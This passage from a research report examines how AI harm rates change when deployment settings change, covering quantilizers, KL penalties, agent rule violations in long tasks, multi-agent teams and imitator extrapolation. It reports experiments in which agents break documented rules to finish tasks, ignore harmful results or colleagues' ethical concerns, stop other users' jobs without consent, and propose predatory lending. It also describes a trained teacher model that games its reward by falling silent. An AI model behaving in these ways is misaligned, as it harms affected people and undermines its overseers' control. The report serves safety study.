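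Choosing among whole plans is safer in this respect but harder, because the system must score each plan before it knows what its tools will return. A plan that allows for different tool results is a policy, and comparing many policies may require a reliable simulation of the task.

Developers of language models face a similar choice with best-of-K sampling, in which the system draws K responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. This makes any response at most K times as likely as under the reference policy. The blockwise version draws K candidates for the next short block of text, keeps the best one, and repeats. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) notes that this in effect scores an exponentially large number of complete responses. With ten candidates for each of 20 blocks, there are up to 10²⁰ combinations.

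The KL divergence shows the same difference on a logarithmic scale. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) gives an upper limit on the KL from the reference policy of ln K − (K − 1)/K for a single choice, and of that amount times the number of blocks for blockwise choice. For K = 10, the limit is about 1.4 for one choice and 28 for 20 blocks.

### Quantilal control

The factor of (1/q)ᵀ is a worst case for harms that depend on a sequence of actions. Jessica Taylor also considered a series of independent decisions, in which no decision affects later situations and the total cost is the sum of the separate costs. If the system quantilizes each decision, the expected cost of each is at most 1/q times the reference policy's. The expected total is therefore also at most 1/q times the reference policy's total, however many decisions there are.

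Quantilal control extends this idea to decisions that affect one another. It uses a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. Being in a state causes a fixed amount of hidden harm, and the harm adds up over time. The designer doesn't know how much harm each state causes, but knows a limit on the reference policy's average harm.

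A policy spends some share of its time in each state, with a chosen weight for each time step. Let R be the largest ratio, over all states, of a new policy's share to the reference policy's. If the reference policy's average harm is at most k, the new policy's is at most R times k. A quantilal policy maximises its average reward minus a penalty proportional to R. If R is 10 and the reference policy spends 0.01% of its time with a live database unprotected, the new policy does so at most 0.1% of the time.

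This avoids the exponential factor because the limit applies to the time spent in each state, not to the probability of each full sequence. If a policy enters a state that the reference policy never enters, the ratio is infinite, so a quantilal policy avoids such states. When the probabilities are known, an algorithm can compute the policy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the model.

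Quantilal control does not need the decisions to be independent, but it assumes that the harm assigned to a state does not depend on how the agent got there. For example, sending an email may be harmless unless the agent has just read a confidential file. The designer can handle this by making "sending an email after reading a confidential file" a separate state, but a model that records every relevant combination can become enormous. The designer also needs correct transition probabilities, which a new tool or permission can change.

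### What happens to agents in longer tasks

The calculations so far show how a given risk accumulates. Recent experiments have tested whether agents become more likely to break rules as their tasks get longer, and the answer depends on what the extra length adds to the task.

Shen and colleagues tested whether agents forget a safety rule. In one example, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting any email. Much later, the user asks it to resume the job but doesn't repeat the rule. Each of the benchmark's 103 scenarios has versions with a short and a long history, and the rule is either restated at the end or appears only in the history. The rest of the task stays the same. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent finished the task but broke the rule.

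| Model | Short history, rule restated | Long history, rule restated | Short history, rule not restated | Long history, rule not restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 2.9% | 0.0% | 9.7% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8% | 0.6% | 5.8% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.1% | 31.1% |
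| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 17.5% | 4.9% | 25.0% |

For most of these models, length alone made little difference when the user restated the rule. GPT-5.5's violation rate stayed at 1.0%, and Qwen-3.6's fell. The exceptions were Llama-3.1-8B and, to a lesser extent, Kimi. Violations became much more common when the agent had to recall the rule from a long history. These histories contained only about 6,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) over 56 to 160 turns, so the experiment does not show what happens with much longer ones.

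In very long tasks, agent software often condenses older parts of the task history to save space. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, warns that this can erase safety rules. For example, a summary might omit a rule against deleting emails because the rule seems irrelevant until the agent is about to delete one.

Shen and colleagues reduced the problem with software that stores the rules, restates the relevant ones and checks each action before it takes effect. With it, GPT-5.5 had no unsafe completions in 515 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6% per task. At that rate, the chance of at least one violation over 100 independent tasks would be 44%. The real upper limit is higher because the 515 runs were five repetitions of the same 103 scenarios.

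More turns can raise the rate of one kind of failure and leave another unchanged. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) reports a test of 180 scenarios in which a simulated attacker had up to four turns with an agent, and then up to ten. The unsafe rate for long-horizon instability, which covers errors that accumulate over many steps, rose from 62.9% to 80.0%. The rate for objective drift, in which the agent moves away from its assigned goal, stayed at 62.9%. If every turn had the same independent chance of failure, a rate of 62.9% after four turns would rise to about 92% after ten. Some runs ended before the limit, which explains part of the gap, but the results also fit a pattern in which the agent fails early in some scenarios and rarely fails in others.

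Newer models seem to keep to their goals better. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift over more than 100,000 tokens. Every agent they evaluated drifted more in long tasks that required it to adapt under adversarial pressure. By contrast, most state-of-the-art models in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) resisted such pressure. In a simulated hedge fund, recent models told to maximise profits generally kept doing so.

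But many of these models drifted too when they continued from the history of a weaker agent that had drifted. This resembles how errors compound in imitation learning, since an agent that behaves well after its own good decisions may fail to correct a bad start. A test that always begins with a clean history would miss this weakness.

Refusals are also hard to predict in long tasks. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) found that agents' refusals of harmful requests shifted inconsistently with the length, type and position of the surrounding text. An evaluator therefore can't apply a standard correction for length to a refusal rate measured on short tasks.

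Long tasks also depend more on persistence, the tendency to keep working until a task is complete, which developers train agents to have. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave agents long operations tasks that they could finish only by breaking a documented rule. Across four models, persistence raised the violation rate from 29.2% to 58.3%. The rate fell when users engaged critically with the agent's work, but stayed high when users were silent, agreed with the agent or said they trusted it.

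These tasks forced the agent to choose between finishing and following the rule, so the rates do not apply to ordinary work. But they suggest that when an operator lengthens a task by removing the person who would have questioned the agent, the task has more steps and each step may also be more likely to cause harm.

### From hundreds of tests to millions of uses

Heavier use doesn't necessarily change the rate of harm per use, but it increases the number of harmful events. The 3,000 clean tests discussed earlier support an upper limit of 0.1% on the reference policy's harm rate. At a million uses a day, that limit allows up to 1,000 harmful responses from the reference policy and up to 100,000 from a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

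Heavier use also brings in rare queries that no tester tried. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate how dangerous the worst of these will be. They begin with a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a response to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. A model may refuse a dangerous question on the first try but answer it once in 1,000 attempts. The method then works as follows:

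1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query, either by sampling many responses or by computing the probability of a particular harmful response.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to estimate the score that only one query in 10,000, or one in 100,000, will reach.

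Suppose the fitted line gives an elicitation probability of one in a million for the top query in 100, and one in 100,000 for the top query in 1,000. The line predicts about 1 in 15,000 for the top query in 10,000, and 1 in 3,000 for the top query in 100,000. Testers can therefore forecast a failure before they have seen one. The straight line is an approximation from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, and it may not hold for every behaviour.

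Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A model generated 100,000 queries for each substance. In most of these experiments, they computed the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes much less compute than sampling and judging full answers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability that any one of 90,000 queries would elicit the harmful output, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

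Across all the tests of the worst query, with 100 to 1,000 test queries and 10,000 to 90,000 deployment queries, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 3,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

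They also estimated aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n responses shows the behaviour when each query gets one response. This is 1 minus the product of (1 − pᵢ) over all the queries, where pᵢ is the chance that query i produces the behaviour. The formula extends the calculation for repeated steps to queries with different risks. Aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is likely to produce the behaviour.

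The method also worked for some behaviours that do not require a malicious user. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many standing instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. However, a model that chooses an answer on a test may not take the same action when it has real tools.

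All these forecasts assume that the test and deployment queries come from the same source. Jones and colleagues drew both from the same pool and varied only the number of queries, by a factor of at most 1,000. In terms of the three-factor formula, they kept the mix of situations P and the policy π fixed and looked further into the tail. They did not test what happens when attackers adapt their queries to the model or when people start using it for new purposes.

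More users often means different users. If a company tests a model on 900 queries from its own staff and then opens it to the public, extending the fitted line to 90,000 more queries estimates the harm as if staff had written those too. Adding a tool creates a similar problem even if the users stay the same, because extrapolating from chat results would miss the drop in refusals that Rodríguez and colleagues found when models had tools.

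## How do different users and other agents change the harm?

A new setting can also change who is on the other side, which may be different people or other AI agents.

Different users can change the harm in three ways. They may ask different things, which changes how often each situation comes up (P in the three-factor formula). They may ask the same thing in circumstances where the same answer does more damage (a higher C). Or they may interpret or follow the answer differently, which also changes C because the harm depends on what they do next. People who interpret answers differently often describe their problems differently too, which changes the policy's input and therefore P.

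### When the mix of users changes

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The histories included 15,555 conversations about health. An AI judge rated the answers for safety from 1 to 7, and a conversation counted as high-risk if its worst answer scored 3 or less. In each country, 21% to 26% of health conversations were high-risk. The rate was 8% to 12% for general health information and 40% to 48% for questions about a particular condition and its care.

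Suppose a health chatbot's high-risk rate in testing is 10% for people who want general information and 40% for people managing a condition. If the second group makes up 10% of the test users, the overall rate is 13%. A hospital then offers the chatbot to its patients, half of whom are managing a condition. The overall rate rises to 25%, although neither group's rate has changed. The table compares this with a change within one group.

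| Setting | Rate, general information | Rate, managing a condition | Share managing a condition | Overall rate | Rate predicted by reweighting the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 10% | 40% | 10% | 13% | 13% |
| Only the mix changes | 10% | 40% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Only one group's rate changes | 10% | 70% | 10% | 16% | 13% |
| Both change | 10% | 70% | 50% | 40% | 25% |

A developer who knows the new proportions can predict the second row by reweighting the test results. In the third row, the people with conditions are more seriously ill than the test users, so the same advice is more often dangerous. The overall rate rises less than in the second row, but reweighting does not predict any of the increase.

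Dividing people into finer groups can sometimes solve this. If the testers recorded how ill each person was, the rise from 40% to 70% may turn out to come from another change in the mix of people, from mild cases to severe ones. Finer groups don't help if the tests included no severe cases, or if the change is in something nobody recorded, such as how closely people follow advice.

Medical statisticians have long dealt with the same problem, which they call case mix. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* gives the example of the Wells score, which estimates whether a patient has a blood clot in a deep vein. Researchers developed it with hospital outpatients, and it does not rule out clots well enough in primary care. When outcomes from both settings are available, the method in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023)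 can separate how much of a fall in performance is due to different inputs and how much is due to different outcomes for the same inputs. The method can compare outcomes only for inputs that occur in both settings.

The mix of uses matters most when risky uses are rare in the test sample. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines conversations for signs of disempowerment, such as a user adopting distorted beliefs or handing over personal decisions to the model. Technical work such as software development made up about 40% of use and carried minimal risk of disempowerment, while the high-risk topics together made up a smaller share. A harm rate averaged over that traffic would be too low for a company that offers the same model as a companion or counsellor.

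### The same answer for a more vulnerable person

For *Safe for Whom?*, professionals with experience in health care or financial advice wrote profiles of clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered general questions that included nothing about the person asking. An AI judge rated each answer twice on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once for a person with a given profile.

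For health questions, the models' average scores were between 5.0 and 5.1 for a generic user, which the scale describes as safe. For highly vulnerable users, the same answers averaged between 2.8 and 3.0, or somewhat unsafe. Scores for financial advice fell slightly less, from 4.6–5.0 to 2.9–3.2. In both areas, answers scored a little higher for users with low vulnerability than for the generic user, so a generic rating can understate how safe the answers are for them.

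In one case, the question was how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The model suggested eating a little less, weighing in once or twice a week and measuring the waist every two weeks. The user in the profile was a 17-year-old who had recently regained weight after anorexia, and this kind of tracking could trigger a relapse. The answer advised people with a history of disordered eating to see a professional, but only at the end.

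Users can reduce the problem by telling the model about themselves, which lets it answer differently. When the questions included five facts about the person, the scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, but they were still about a point lower than the scores the judge gave without seeing the profile.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella applied a similar method to real users. In 5,657 health conversations from their dataset, the user had revealed something relevant in an earlier chat, and they had the judge rate the answers again with that information. The share of high-risk conversations rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, for example from 26% to 43% in Brazil. About a quarter of the conversations that had seemed low-risk became high-risk. The share rose most for fitness advice, from 28–38% to 55–68%, because exercise or diet plans that suit most people can be dangerous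 for someone with an ulcer or a recent operation.

Neither study checked the judge's scores against those of medical experts or observed whether anyone came to harm. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also told the judge, in the second round only, that it could score highly vulnerable users one point lower than the usual rules would give. The average drop was 0.6 to 0.7 points, so this instruction may explain much of it, but it can't explain the 12% to 15% of conversations whose scores dropped by three points or more.

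### How people use medical advice

A model may answer well when given a complete description of a problem, yet be of little use to people who have to describe the problem themselves. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in a randomised study of 1,298 UK adults, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

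Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted health website. Each participant received up to two medical scenarios and had to choose a level of care and name the relevant conditions. The researchers collected 600 responses from each of the four groups, and also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

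| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named at least one relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

The control group did better at naming conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of the people who used a model. Model users did not differ significantly from the control group in the level of care they chose, so the models did not measurably worsen or improve that choice compared with what people would have done anyway.

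The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, or about 69% on average, which is about 26 percentage points lower than when they had the full scenario. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description, and in nine of those the user never added more symptoms. The 26-point drop therefore comes mostly from a change in the model's input. Participants named a relevant condition in their final answers at least 34 points less often than the models did in the conversations, and this further drop comes from a change in what people did with the output. Choosing the right condition was hard because the models suggested an average of 2.2 per conversation, and only about a third of the suggestions were correct.

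Small differences in wording also mattered. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, well above the real participants' rate, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did. A developer therefore can't rely on simulated users to estimate how real ones will fare.

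The participants were imagining an illness, and the models date from 2024. Newer models may be better at asking questions, as doctors do when they take a patient's history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study in which the history and the referral letter were enough to reach the accepted diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients.

Training may also help people use the answers. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 participants. Students with access to a language model chose the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. The cases differed from those in Bean and colleagues' study, so the students' training may not be the only reason for the better result.

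A user who wants to do harm is less dangerous if they fail to use the model well. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which novices attempted a series of tasks in a real laboratory. Access to language models did not improve their completion rate, although so few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed an effect. But *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. A harm estimate for dangerous biological advice therefore depends on whether the users can carry out the practical steps.

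### Teams of agents with a shared goal

When an agent joins a team, other agents decide much of what it sees. A manager agent may give it one part of a job without showing it the whole problem, which an agent working alone would have seen. Its mistakes may also do more or less harm than before, depending on whether another agent catches them.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. It tested five Claude models on two programming tasks. The first was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it was impossible to do both. The second was to write a news recommender that attracts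 views while avoiding misinformation, and these targets also conflicted.

On the sepsis task, the share of cases caught by Mythos Preview, the most capable of the models, was 59 percentage points lower for a team than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the recommender task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So a developer can't predict a team's behaviour from the model's general ability, or from how a team did on another task.

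Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. A larger team should have more chances to catch a mistake. If a single agent tests the finished program 90% of the time, nine independent agents are less likely to test it only if each agent's chance of testing it is below about 23%. The programmers in these teams tended to keep to their own parts, and some saw bad results and ignored them, explained them away or said another agent should fix them.

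To measure this, an AI judge recorded whether any agent in each run had tested the complete program on real data, seen harmful results and tried to fix them. Controlling for these three behaviours reduced the average sepsis gap from 24 points to 4, a fall of 84%. On the recommender task, it reduced the gap by only 16%, which was not statistically significant. Even the sepsis result is a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the team structures but not the behaviours.

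They also tried to bring the teams back to the level of a single agent. The table shows the improvement over an ordinary team in percentage points, averaged across the five models. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught in the first task, and the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation in the second.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
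| Written safety specification from the manager | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| One programmer named as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Specification and safety lead together | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| A single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead could change any part of the program, whoever had written it. Combining this role with the written specification was the most reliable remedy, although it only partly closed the recommender gap for Opus 4.6. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either.

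Because the two goals conflicted, a higher safety score generally came with higher costs or fewer views. The teams and the single agents had the same instructions but struck a different balance, and some operators might prefer the team's. Shen, Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern across 12 tasks in an earlier study, *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*. When asked how a bank could earn more from consumer loans, a single Opus 4.1 agent declined to target the most profitable customers because that would be predatory lending. A team of the same model proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering to refinance their loans automatically. Some agents in these consulting teams ignored colleagues who raised ethical concerns, or left them out of later conversations. The gaps between teams and single agents on the consulting tasks were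 much smaller with Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent.

### Agents that work for different people

Agents may also interact without sharing a goal, as when several people's assistants use the same calendar or budget. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served every user with a group in which each user had a separate agent. The comparison covered 77 scenarios in four simulated environments. In the groups discussed below, the agents could message one another.

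| Shared resource | Measure | Opus 5: one agent | Opus 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: one agent | Sonnet 5: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the maximum | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for software changes | Value of changes released, as a share of the maximum | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

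In the fourth environment, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents did.

Most of these scores measure lost value rather than harm, but the clinic result comes closer to measuring harm. When the facts about an urgent patient arrived over several calls, GPT-5.6-sol failed in 7% of cases as a single agent and in 43% as a group of separate agents.

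The failures had different causes. In the computing task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% as groups grew from four agents to sixteen. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. In the group bookings, someone nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but it arrived in time in only 47% to 67% of cases.

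The remedies that worked also depended on the task. At the clinic, instructions that included a rule against sending urgent patients elsewhere raised Opus 5's success rate from 71% to 95%, higher than the single agent's. For group bookings, letting only a lead agent place the order worked no better than running the failed cases again. Software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed cases, compared with 46% for a plain rerun. Paliskara and colleagues point out that nobody may be able to appoint a leader or set rules when agents from different owners meet.

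If each agent in a team quantilizes separately, the increases in risk multiply, as they do when a single agent quantilizes every step. Suppose that under the reference policies a programmer agent writes a dangerous bug in one task out of 1,000, and a reviewer agent approves such a bug one time in 100. A dangerous bug then gets through in one task out of 100,000. If both agents are quantilizers with q = 0.1, one can get through in as many as one task out of 1,000, a hundredfold increase.

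## What does a learned reference policy do in situations it has never seen?

Quantilizers and KL penalties require the probability that the reference policy takes each action. When the trusted policy is a group of people, nobody can look these probabilities up, so developers train an imitator on records of what the people did and use it as the reference policy. The records cover only the situations that the people met. If a new tool or permission creates a different situation, the imitator still produces probabilities, but they depend on how it extrapolates.

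Training an imitator keeps KL(people‖imitator) small, and the KL penalty keeps KL(system‖imitator) small. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that keeping both small puts no limit on KL(system‖people). Suppose that clerks never pay a refund without approval, but their imitator does so one time in 1,000. KL(people‖imitator) is then only 0.001. If a system copies the imitator exactly, KL(system‖imitator) is zero, but KL(system‖people) is infinite because the system sometimes pays a refund without approval, which the clerks never do.

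### An imitator that rules out too little

Cohen and colleagues study a Bayesian imitator. It assigns weights to many hypotheses about how the people behave, then shifts weight towards those that best predict the records. Its action probabilities are the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

One hypothesis might be that a clerk always follows the refund policy. Another might be that the clerk follows it until a payments tool appears, and then pays every request. If the records contain no payments tool, both hypotheses predict them equally well, so the records don't change their relative weights, and the imitator can favor the first only because it is simpler. In the theory, each extra bit in the program that expresses a hypothesis halves its starting weight. If the clause about the payments tool adds 20 bits, the second hypothesis has about a millionth of the first one's weight.

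The argument then has four steps:

1. After an event that the records do not contain, the imitator gives some probability to actions the people would never take, because it has no evidence against them.
2. It gives more of this probability to behaviour that is simple to describe.
3. Seeking the highest possible reward is simple to describe. A short program can state the reward and search for the actions that maximise it.
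4. A system trained on that reward can make this behaviour nearly certain, and the KL for doing so is limited by the length of the description.

Theorem 1 in the paper says that after an unprecedented event, some policy gets almost the highest achievable reward while staying close to the imitator, however careful the people were. Measured in bits, the limit is

KL(π‖ξ) < K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d

Here π is the reward-seeking policy, ξ is the imitator, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies something. U is the reward function and E is the event. The third term is the length of a number that the program uses to determine when its search has succeeded. This number is the target reward v multiplied by the probability that the Bayesian model gave to the history so far. The constant d covers the search code and doesn't depend on the event or the length of the task.

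To prove this, Cohen and colleagues pair every hypothesis with a modified copy that behaves identically until E and then follows π. If the modification adds Δ bits, the copies together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that π gives it, so the KL is at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats (the natural-logarithm units used for KL earlier).

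If Δ is 100 bits, the total KL is at most 69 nats for the rest of the system's task. Over 10,000 actions, that averages at most 0.007 nats per action, which a developer monitoring the average could easily overlook.

To conclude from the theorem that the reward-seeking policy is harmful, we must assume that the highest rewards come from behaviour the designer did not want, as in the pinball game. The system must also be capable enough to find the policy.

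A quantilizer that chooses among complete plans is harder to exploit. If the imitator gives a harmful plan a probability of 2^−30 (about one in a billion), a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can raise that probability to at most about one in ten million. This protection is much weaker if the system quantilizes every step, because the increases multiply across steps.

### Why more training data helps so slowly

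The number of recorded actions does not appear in the theorem's limit. More records help only because they include more of the simple events, so the next unprecedented event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest new thing that happened to you last month with the simplest new thing that happened in your second month of life.

They prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof relies on the fact that reaching time step T is always unprecedented, and there is always some later T with a short description, such as 10^100. A system can imitate the reference policy until that step, with zero KL divergence, and then switch to different behavior.

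This proof places no limit on how long the system has to wait, and no real deployment will reach step 10^100. A change of setting is a more practical concern because it introduces a simple new event immediately. "A payments tool is available" is easy to describe, and it would still be new after adding a million more records from before the tool existed. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

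### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also looked for this kind of amplification in a language model. They used Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, to generate a conversation between a teacher and a student. They then trained the teacher by reinforcement learning, with the original Mixtral as its reference policy. The reward was another model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how positive the student's replies were.

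Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the teacher had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats. The researchers built the budget into the system because an ordinary per-token penalty was hard to tune. A small penalty stopped mattering once the teacher found a high-reward strategy, and a large one kept the teacher from learning at all.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher used most of its budget on the first few silences. After those, the original model also predicted more silence, so staying silent used little of the remaining budget. With 10 nats, the teacher moved towards the same strategy but could not reliably keep the student silent. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the original model to the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time and to the 10-nat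 teacher 84.7% of the time.

Under a budget of 10 nats, behaviour that the original model shows in about one in 22,000 conversations can become certain after training. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly say nothing to a student who had just written "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the trained teacher was further from human behaviour than from the model's imitation of it, but they did not check this against the training data.

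Doubling the conversation length under the same total KL budget halved the average KL per token. But silence became more frequent with the 20-nat budget and stayed about as frequent with the 10-nat budget. A developer who watched only the per-token average would have concluded that the longer conversations were closer to the reference policy.

The experiment supports the claim that a system can amplify simple behaviour with only a small KL divergence. It doesn't test the third step of the argument, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. It also involved no unprecedented event, and the resulting teacher was rude but not dangerous. There were only three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the teacher had learned too little.

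### Later evidence, and how far the theorem applies

Later work has tested related problems rather than repeating this experiment. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small mathematics model until its score on a separate competition test peaked. They used that version as the reference policy and continued training with four sizes of KL penalty. The three smaller penalties, including the size commonly used, only delayed a fall in the score. The largest prevented the fall but also stopped the model from improving.

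Huang and colleagues' explanation is that the penalty is large when a model does things the reference policy rarely does, but much smaller when it abandons most of the methods the reference policy uses, so the model can narrow to a few shortcuts. GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, attribute a similar narrowing to the training objective itself, regardless of the algorithm used to optimize it. Both studies make the amplification of narrow behaviour more plausible, but neither measured harm or tested an imitator after an unprecedented event.

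In later theoretical work, *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that the penalty keeps actions that are unlikely under the base model from becoming very likely. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that errors in the reward do more damage as the penalty gets smaller. Both results are compatible with Theorem 1, which concerns cases where the imitator gives a bad action too high a probability for the penalty to prevent it.

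The theorem is about Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible program and that no computer can run exactly. Cohen and colleagues give two reasons to think it applies to real networks. Language models train on an objective that is also the right one for a Bayesian predictor, and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever has argued that neural networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs. But nobody can calculate Δ for a real network, or show that the network gives weight to a hypothesis like "until a payments tool appears". The theorem is a reason to distrust a small KL in a new setting, but it can't be used to estimate a harm rate.

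### An imitator that is falsely certain

In practice, neural imitators can also fail in the opposite way, by ruling out too much. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained networks to imitate experts in simulated robot tasks, such as opening a door with a mechanical hand. For each situation, the network produced an average movement and a variance, which sets how widely movements spread around that average.

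A good imitator should have a large variance in unfamiliar situations, since the expert might do many things there. The networks' variance was small near the demonstrations and fell almost to zero elsewhere. The training objective rewards a network for fitting the demonstrations but does not require it to have a large variance in other situations.

This makes the KL penalty very large in situations the demonstrations don't cover. If the system's and the imitator's movements have the same standard deviation s, and their averages differ by m, the KL is m²/(2s²). For m = 0.1, the KL is 0.5 when s = 0.1 but 5,000 when s = 0.001. The penalty then pulls the system strongly towards the imitator's unsupported guess. Rudner and colleagues found that this made learning slow and unstable and led to worse final policies.

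A minimum variance would keep the penalty from exploding, but the penalty would still pull the system towards poor guesses. Rudner and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows with distance from its data, and the resulting systems learned much better. They measured performance on movement tasks, and did not measure harm or test imitators that produce text.

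To see how each kind of imitator affects a guarantee, suppose a payments tool becomes available and the only choices are to pay a refund immediately or ask for approval. The clerks would always ask. The table uses invented probabilities and a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

| Reference policy | Chance of paying without approval | Limit for the quantilizer | KL if the system always pays | KL if the system always asks |
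|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clerks themselves | 0 | 0 | Infinite | 0 |
| Imitator that rules out too little | 0.1% | 10% | 6.9 | 0.001 |
| Falsely certain imitator, right guess | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| Falsely certain imitator, wrong guess | 99.99% | 100% | 0.0001 | 9.2 |

The 1/q rule is correct in every row, but it limits harm relative to the imitator rather than the clerks. In the last row, the KL penalty discourages the system from asking. All four reference policies could have behaved identically in the old setting, so a harm estimate from that setting would not show which row applies.

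### An imitator that asks for help

One proposed remedy is to have the imitator defer to a person when it is uncertain. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed an imitator that keeps several plausible models of the demonstrator. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose with the remaining probability.

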